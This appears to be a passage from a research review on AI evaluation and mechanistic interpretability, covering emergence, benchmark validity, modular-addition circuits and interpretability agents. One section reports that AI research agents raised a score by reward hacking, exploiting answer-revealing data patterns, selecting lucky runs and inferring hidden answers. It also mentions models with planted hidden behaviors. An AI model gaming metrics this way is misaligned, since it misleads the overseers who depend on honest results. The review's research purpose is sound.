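Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the exam questions with two smooth metrics and still found the threshold. One of the metrics, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0.75. A model that puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others scores 1.02 on average. The second model could improve its score to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning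 any answers. Du and colleagues saw improvements of this kind while the loss was still above the threshold, but they didn't count them because the scores were still no better than guessing. A researcher who plotted the Brier score without working out the score for guessing might have reported smooth progress.

Later work partly supports the loss view. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that models of different sizes acquired several sequence-recall abilities at about the same loss, although larger models reached that loss after fewer training examples. The smallest model was an exception for one ability.

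Loss also has problems as a measure. It depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing the losses of models trained on different data. Berti and colleagues cite two models that had matching perplexity, which is calculated from loss, but performed very differently on later tasks because the data had changed.

Berti and colleagues describe two further ways to define emergence. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, with different random seeds. Near the size at which the ability appears, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. A curve with one model per size could therefore look sharp or smooth depending on which seeds the researcher used. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no performance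 curve can show whether an ability is emergent, because an ability should count as emergent only if the network has developed a simpler internal mechanism that explains it. Applying that definition requires looking inside the model, which nobody has done for most of the 137 abilities in the original list.

A model can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another without contradiction. But anyone who wants to know whether larger models will bring surprises still has to choose a definition before they can use experiments to find out.

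### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully benchmark creators make such choices. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned a benchmark and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522. Compared with human decisions on 50 papers, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false inclusions, was 84%. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 and filled in a questionnaire about each one, covering the property the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and its creators' claims.

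Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere. The commonest ones were:

- **Missing or disputed definitions.** About 22% of the papers didn't define the property. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, as often happens with terms like "harmlessness". So only about 41% of all the papers gave a definition that is widely agreed upon.
- **Questions chosen for convenience.** In 12.3% of the papers, the creators took all their questions from data that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did this for part of the benchmark. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
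- **No statistics.** Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- **No argument for validity.** Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what its creators say it measures.

Choosing test problems for convenience can change what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

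Bean and colleagues end their review with eight recommendations, which they apply to GSM8K, a set of English math word problems that Du and colleagues also used.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the property | States the scope clearly, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from reasoning |
| Measure only that property | Its creators gave their own model a calculator, but didn't build one into the benchmark, so other teams' scores may also reflect arithmetic |
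| Choose representative questions | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the questions, but there are no reworded versions |
| Explain the limits of reused data | Doesn't apply, because all the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Has no hidden questions, and models do much worse on similar new ones |
| Compare models statistically | Has many questions, and its creators report the spread over several runs |
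| Analyze the errors | Its creators didn't, although later researchers did |
| Argue for validity | Explains how it differs from older math sets, but not how math problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training, so a high score may reflect memory. Similarly, an AI agent asked to explain a mechanism may be relying on memory if the explanation is already online.

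Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but they question the inference from solving these problems to reasoning logically. Measures often go wrong this way, and checking the data and code for errors would not reveal the problem.

The review by Bean and colleagues leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and the screening model may have discarded some relevant papers. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so experts often disagreed even about the categories in the questionnaire. The review also didn't test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict real-world performance better than others do.

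### Agents that raised a score without solving the problem

An automated researcher given a flawed measure can find its flaws much faster than a person would. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic released in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future models smarter than the people supervising them.

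The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. A student that reaches 75% accuracy with a 60% accurate teacher and an 80% ceiling has a PGR of 0.75.

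Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total, at a cost of roughly $18,000. They proposed their own methods, ran experiments, and shared code and results on a forum. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, but couldn't see the correct answers. Their best PGR was 0.97.

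The agents did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect the network's internals. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. The comparison with people is uneven because the two researchers were tuning existing methods and had much less time. The server also scored the agents on the same test set throughout, so Wen and colleagues describe that set as effectively a validation set. Some of the 0.97 score could come from fitting it.

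The agents also found several ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On a math task, an agent used a pattern in the data that revealed most of the right answers, and on a coding task, agents found a way to check the answers directly. Others ran the same method many times and kept the luckiest result, or used their scores to work out some of the hidden answers. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the team detected and disqualified these entries.

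PGR is supposed to measure how much of a strong model's ability a weak teacher can bring out. If the student gets its answers from a pattern in the data instead, PGR goes up even though the teacher has contributed nothing. Testing a method on data from a different source is a common way to catch such shortcuts, but on math and coding the shortcuts also worked on the different data the team had set aside. The agents therefore did their main search on chat preferences, which were harder to game.

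Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods from the chat task to math and coding. The agents could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code.

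The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, where it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists it as one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not get a strong enough signal from Sonnet 4, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences. They also think the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

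Even if a method worked everywhere, a weak model might not be a good stand-in for a person. The errors of a model with half a billion parameters may be nothing like those people make when they judge work they don't fully understand. PGR can't show such a difference, because it doesn't use any human judgments.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic says it chose the problem for its single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

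### What can be automated

Many of the checks in this section are tedious, and software or AI agents can do much of the work. An agent could audit a benchmark by solving each question several ways, rewording it and flagging any where the official answer looks wrong. It could also rerun the whole test with a different prompt. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their ranking of models with an earlier study's and found an average rank correlation of only 0.25 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.74 on ten others. The cause was probably how the prompts led models to format their answers, so the scores were partly measuring formatting.

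Software can also compare measures with each other. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. They grouped the benchmarks by the property that each was meant to measure, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable or barely distinguishable scores, they found:

- Benchmarks for reasoning often agreed with benchmarks for knowledge as well as they agreed with each other, so the scores can't tell the two properties apart.
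- Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed weakly or not at all.
- Benchmarks scored by a language model tended to agree with one another, whatever they were meant to measure. How a benchmark was scored predicted agreement better than the property did.

The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

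These correlations can help identify a suspicious benchmark, but not what is wrong with it. If two safety benchmarks disagree, one may be faulty, or their creators may have meant different things by "safe". Two benchmarks may also agree only because more capable models do better on almost everything, an effect Desai and colleagues didn't remove.

Planted controls are more direct. A researcher builds a model known to have the property, runs the measure on it and on an ordinary model, and sees whether the scores differ. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with deliberately planted hidden behaviors, for testing ways to find them. Agents could build many such models cheaply and test a new measure on all of them. However, someone has to decide what to plant, and a planted behavior may be easier to detect than one that arises on its own.

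All of these checks need a description of the property being measured. Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, automatically generates tests for any behavioral trait, but a person still has to choose the trait and describe it. Language models can draft definitions and may become good at it, but there is little evidence yet on how well they do, partly because no program can score a definition. Even the TasteVal tasks with a hidden score gave the models a true score to guess at. No such score exists when researchers define "deception" or "reasoning" for the first time, and an agent doing that work could choose a definition that guarantees the result it expects.

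Sometimes a definition changes because people realize they want something else. A benchmark that only counts how often a model refuses harmful requests gives full marks to a model that refuses everything. Researchers decided that refusing harmless requests was also a failure and built separate benchmarks to measure it. In the data from Desai and colleagues, models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on these newer benchmarks.

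## Interpreting a new mechanism: the case of modular addition

With a good measure, researchers can establish that a network has an ability, but they have to look inside the network to find the mechanism. Networks that learn modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic in which OpenAI's team noticed grokking, are a useful case because several teams have analyzed them and described the mechanism differently.

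### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through these examples it generalized to the rest. The network stores an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, for each possible input. The embeddings pass through the attention heads and then through 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (an operation called ReLU). The network then gives every possible answer a score, or logit, and predicts the answer with the highest one.

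The team concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus, and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The computation has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply and add these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

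$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights rotate the result back by each candidate answer c and use what is left as the score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the correct answer is 1. With k = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4°, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, which is the position of the number 1. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.623, and its sine is about 0.782. The score for c = 1 is therefore 0.623² + 0.782² = 1, the highest possible.

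The table shows the scores for every candidate answer at each of the three frequencies available when p = 7.

| Frequency k | c=0 | c=1 | c=2 | c=3 | c=4 | c=5 | c=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

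One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its lead over the runners-up is only 0.38. With 113 numbers, the runner-up would score about 0.998 against the right answer's 1. Adding frequencies widens the gap because each has different runners-up. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies.

### Finding the right way to look

Tom Lieberum, one of the team, built a very simple network that still grokked and noticed that its internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Nanda then worked out the algorithm, relying heavily on the Fourier transform, which expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves.

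As Nanda explains in an earlier write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the evidence that waves have a special role is how few of them the network needs. Being able to rewrite the embeddings as waves proves nothing by itself, because any list of 113 numbers can be rewritten exactly as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. If waves had no special role, the embeddings should contain all 56 frequencies in roughly equal amounts, but only six had a noticeable size. The team then ran a series of checks, including ablations, in which they deleted part of the network's internal signal and measured the loss again.

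| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit each neuron with sines, cosines and their products at one frequency | Reproduces over 85% of the variance in 433 of 512 neurons |
| Fit the logits with cos(w(a+b−c)) at the five frequencies | Reproduces 95% of the variance |
| Delete any one of the five frequencies from the logits | Loss rises significantly |
| Delete everything except the five frequencies | Loss falls by 70% |
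| Delete the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines | Loss rises to 5.27, worse than guessing (4.73) |

A pipeline could run all of these checks on a new network, but people decided to look at waves in the first place. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he spent a week and a half staring at the weights to work out the algorithm and another week or two refining it. He called it "emphatically not obvious in foresight", though he knows of a DeepMind researcher who came up with the same algorithm independently.

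A program that applied a Fourier transform to every table of weights and flagged those made up of only a few waves would have found the pattern within seconds. But someone would first have had to think of trying the Fourier transform, and other tasks may need a transform that nobody has included in the program.

Even with the waves in view, one step surprised Nanda. Attention is the obvious place for a transformer to multiply two values, but this network also used its neurons, which only add and cut off negative values. He found that if a neuron adds 0.5 to cos(ka) + cos(kb), writing k for the frequency's angle per step, its output is approximately

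$$0.71+0.695\cos(ka)+0.695\cos(kb)+0.43\cos(ka)\cos(kb)$$

The last term is the product that the algorithm needs.

Knowing the mechanism also let the team track how it formed during grokking. They took snapshots of the network from earlier in training and calculated how well each would do using only the five frequencies. This restricted loss began falling after about 1,400 passes through the data, while the ordinary loss on unseen pairs stayed high until about 9,400. So the addition circuit grew gradually, and the sudden improvement came as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on mechanisms, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

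### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had fixed attention weights that didn't depend on the input. Both learned to add, and in both the number embeddings lay on circles. A researcher who looked only at the embeddings would have concluded that both networks used the Clock, Zhong and colleagues' name for the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found.

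The ordinary transformer did use the Clock. The other network averaged the two points on the circle to get their midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to find which line is closest to the midpoint. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the Clock as adding angles and the Pizza as adding vectors. Adding angles requires multiplication, but the Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute.

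The Pizza's score for an answer has an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the center:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, this does not change which answer scores highest, but the highest score varies with the pair.

| Pair that sums to 1 | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
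|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The Pizza struggles with 2 + 6 because the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the center.

This dependence on a − b revealed the difference, since it was strong in the network with fixed attention and absent in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Clock formula reproduced about 75% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Pizza formula reproduced 99%. A researcher with no other formula to try might have accepted 75% as a decent fit to a messy network.

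They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. In the Pizza, a small change to a's embedding has the same effect as the same change to b's, because the network uses only their average. In the Clock, the effects generally differ. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

These results showed that other networks can have the same behavior and the same circles as Nanda and colleagues' network but work differently. They didn't overturn what Nanda and colleagues had said about their own network. Nanda and colleagues had repeated their analysis with other random seeds, depths, primes and amounts of training data, with broadly consistent results. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the network could use its attention, on a scale from 0 to 1. Low settings mostly produced Pizzas and high settings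 mostly produced Clocks. The change from one to the other was fairly sharp, and it happened at a higher setting in wider networks.

Assigning the two labels also took some judgment. When their tests disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat dependence on a − b as decisive. They define the Pizza by this pattern in the outputs because any circuit that only adds the embeddings will produce it. Their comparison also leaves out most of the networks they trained. Among the transformers that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings circular enough to include. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, which the team left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The two claims may be compatible, since Zhong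 and colleagues used a strict cut-off (99.5% on a scale of circularity), but the clean picture of circles comes partly from the choice of networks to examine.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks that involve combining elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another, called S₅, where combining two reorderings means carrying out one and then the other.

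Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such groups. The network represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. It then scores each answer c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}$$

The trace is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score.

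The evidence resembled that of Nanda and colleagues. In a network trained on S₅, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only those two cut the loss by 70%. Removing the parts the algorithm needs destroyed performance. The account also explained why the strange trigonometry of modular addition worked, which probably made it more convincing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that networks trained on S₅ and S₆ divide the group's elements into cosets, which are equal-sized, non-overlapping blocks. For example, the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place form a coset of S₅. Determining which of the five places the first object ends up in rules out 80% of the candidate answers, and combining enough facts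 of this kind leaves only one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked. Each matrix permutes the same small set of vectors. In the main example from S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and reordering the five objects reorders the five vectors in the same way. The reorderings that send one particular vector to another form a coset, so both the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found and the cosets were actually present.

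The earlier checks showed that the matrices were present and that the network depended on them, but not how neurons that only add and cut off negative values could multiply matrices. Wu and colleagues suggest that each neuron handles a particular pair of vectors, so the neurons don't need to multiply matrices in general. Adding up all the pairs gives a score that depends only on which element would have to go between a and b for the combination to equal the candidate answer c. When c is the right answer, that element is the one that changes nothing, and Wu and colleagues prove that this gives the highest score for some families of matrices.

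### One algorithm for the variants

By this point researchers had several separate explanations for closely related networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these explanations describe versions of the same algorithm. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

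They expected networks adding modulo a composite number, such as 66, to split the problem in this way. Early results fit this expectation, because the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the theorem. In their version, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, a group of numbers that are neighbors on that frequency's circle.

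In the table of scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 to 1, 4 and 5, and frequency 3 to 1, 3 and 6. Only 1, the correct answer, appears in all three groups.

McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers with adjustable attention, transformers with fixed attention, and networks with no attention, using one to four layers. Once they rescaled each neuron's frequency to 1, first-layer neurons from all three architectures looked alike. Earlier studies had mostly used prime moduli and a few representative networks. A prime modulus has no exact cosets of this kind, which made the resemblance to the Chinese Remainder Theorem harder to see.

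The theory also accounts for the small number of frequencies, which grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, when the modulus is 113, six random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

In deeper transformers, simple waves fit the first layer well, but fitting the later layers also requires terms like the Clock's. McCracken and colleagues don't know why networks with learned embeddings use a handful of frequencies when some simpler networks use every available one. They ask whether they and earlier researchers have missed something the networks are learning. Their claim about groups other than modular addition and S₅ is a conjecture.

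### Choosing among descriptions

Experiments can distinguish some of these descriptions. For example, the Clock and the Pizza predict different scores for 2 + 6. But a rotation is a two-by-two matrix, so for modular addition the Clock and the matrix algorithm produce the same scores up to a factor of two, from the same ingredients. Measuring the network more carefully wouldn't favor either description. Chughtai and colleagues prefer matrices because the same description also covers reorderings, but a reader who only wants to know how the network adds will probably find the rotation easier.

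McCracken and colleagues instead leave out whatever distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. They compare their description to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. It helps predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will learn. But predicting which sums will fail if part of the network is damaged requires the more detailed description. When all but one circle was removed, the Pizza network failed at particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

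Another purpose is to learn something that applies to larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. To answer a question like "What month is six months after August?", the model reuses its machinery for ordinary decimal addition, which consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The small networks also use circles, but the larger model does not use a separate twelve-step clock for months. For this purpose, the general idea of numbers on circles has been more useful than the exact algorithm of any small network.

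In a later review of his write-up, Nanda says its main value was to prove that people can reverse-engineer a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network at all. He considers the algorithm itself much less interesting and thinks people often overrate it.

### What proofs and causal tests can settle

Part of this choice can be made mechanical. Wu and colleagues convert an explanation into a verifier, a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. It works in three steps:

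1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate by how much the right answer leads the others in the idealized network.
3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones.

If the lead is too big for the differences to overturn, the real network must answer that input correctly. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can lower the minimum but can't make it false. A better explanation should raise the minimum or make it faster to calculate.

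The simplest verifier tries all 14,400 pairs of elements in S₅ and doesn't need an explanation of how the network works. Wu and colleagues' verifier, built on their explanation, ran three times faster and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Such a guarantee is stronger evidence for an explanation than another good fit to the logits, and it doesn't depend on which explanation a reader finds more elegant.

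Stricter causal tests help in a similar way. Stander and colleagues warn that evidence for a circuit is often observational, and urge researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. The best tests are those where rival explanations predict different results, like the tests that distinguished the Clock from the Pizza. Deleting the parts that should matter if an explanation is correct is a weaker test, because Chughtai and colleagues' account passed it despite missing the five vectors.

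Even a proof leaves several decisions to people:

- A failed proof is ambiguous. For the networks without a 95% guarantee, the explanation may be incomplete, or the verifier's estimate of the possible differences may be too pessimistic. The same goes for the failure to get a guarantee from the earlier explanations, since a cleverer translation might do better.
- Speed and tightness can conflict. Trying every input gives a perfect guarantee and no understanding, so someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter proof.
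- The guarantee is about accuracy. An explanation can do well on it without helping anyone predict what happens on a different task or in a larger model, where the inputs are too numerous to check and "correct" may have no exact definition.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with wave-shaped weights will add correctly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The proof shows that such a solution works, but only measurements of trained networks can show that they use it.

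Once two explanations are stated precisely, comparing them is close to a scored task, and an agent could test many variations against a verifier. The verifier can reject an explanation that leaves out the five vectors, but the rejection doesn't show that vectors are what is missing.

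## How well AI agents explain mechanisms

Nanda spent about three weeks working out how one small network adds, and other teams were still revising the explanation two years later. Large models contain far more circuits than people could study at that pace. Programs can locate many circuits by cutting connections one at a time and checking whether the behavior persists. Explaining what the remaining components do is still mostly manual, but researchers have begun to give this work to AI agents.

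### What an interpretability agent does

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. A person gives the agent 20 example prompts for a task and a list of the components in the circuit that performs it. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Most of the components are attention heads, but one circuit also includes MLPs, the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer.

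The agent can call four tools:

- **Attention patterns** show where a head attends in a given prompt.
- **The logit lens** applies the model's final output step to a vector from the middle of the network, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.
- **Activation patching** copies one component's output from a run on a second prompt into a run on the first, and measures how the prediction changes.
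- **Token positions** list the tokens of a prompt with their numbers, so that the agent can point the other tools at the right place.

Of these, only activation patching tests cause and effect. Suppose the second prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer is John. If patching one head's output from that run makes the model favor John in the original prompt, the head's output depends on who is giving the drink. If the patch changes nothing, the head probably doesn't matter for that distinction, at least with these two prompts.

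The agent studies one component at a time, starting from attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It often writes its own prompts. For one head in the IOI task, it tried a sentence about a company and a client to see whether the head depended on people's names. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds before settling on a description. Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped components with similar descriptions, without running more experiments.

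### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained. The original researchers had sorted each circuit's 8 to 64 components into two to seven groups by function. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest human one. The agent's descriptions often matched the right group, but they rarely reproduced a whole human analysis.

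This test is fairly lenient because GPT-5 has to pick one of the human descriptions. If a circuit has only two groups, GPT-5 has a good chance of matching even a vague description to the right one.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a simpler system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 received the results of a fixed set of experiments, including patching with randomly chosen second prompts, and described each component in a single answer. This system did about as well as the agent, so being able to design experiments, the main reason to use an agent, didn't consistently improve the score.

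The fixed experiments may have been enough for these circuits. Alternatively, the agent's extra experiments may have been useful in ways the score couldn't measure. The agent tested whether its descriptions held up on new kinds of prompts, which earns no credit in a comparison with a published label. Both systems may also have started with partial knowledge of the answers.

### Remembered answers and doubtful labels

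When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything, it listed the heads by layer and number along with their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published analysis. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognized the task and seldom used the original paper's vocabulary. The simpler system did once describe a head as a "name mover", the original paper's term. Even for a circuit it didn't report knowing, Claude could still guess an algorithm close to the published one. Researchers have described only a few kinds of component in detail, so a guess based on the literature has good odds of being right.

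To separate memory from reasoning, the team corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

$$\text{result shown}=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

At α = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only noise. Accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7 and then dropped sharply for both systems. If the answers had come entirely from memory, noise wouldn't have lowered accuracy. But accuracy may have stayed flat for so long either because the systems recovered the pattern from noisy data or because they needed only a hint of it to recall an answer they had already seen.

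The agent also disagreed with some human labels for good reasons. The original analysis of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, a small open model, describes head 2.6 as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head gave its highest attention weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, both systems found that several heads didn't consistently behave as their human labels described.

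The grading counts each of these disagreements as an error by the agent. An agent that had memorized the doubtful label would have scored higher than one that tested it. The 42% doesn't prove the label wrong, though, since the head may behave differently in the IOI prompts than in ordinary text. Someone still has to decide how consistent a pattern must be to justify a label.

### A score that needs no human labels

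Haklay and colleagues propose a different way to grade the groups. If two heads do the same job, then swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (its key and query weights, KQ) and another that determines what it copies (its value and output weights, OV). The team swaps each set separately, runs the model on 40 examples and measures how far the probabilities for the next token move. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

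$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A head scores below zero if it is closer to another group than to its own.

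The table shows the average silhouette score for five of the six circuits.

| Task and model | Human groups | Agent | Single-answer system | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colored objects, GPT-2 medium | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

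Both systems beat random grouping, but the human groups usually scored highest. Scores varied widely between runs, and the agent's best run on the acronym task reached 0.30, well above the human groups. Runs with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the human groups, except on Pythia-160M, where there was no relationship. The Pythia-160M circuit includes the doubtful previous-token head, but one head in 14 probably can't account for the result.

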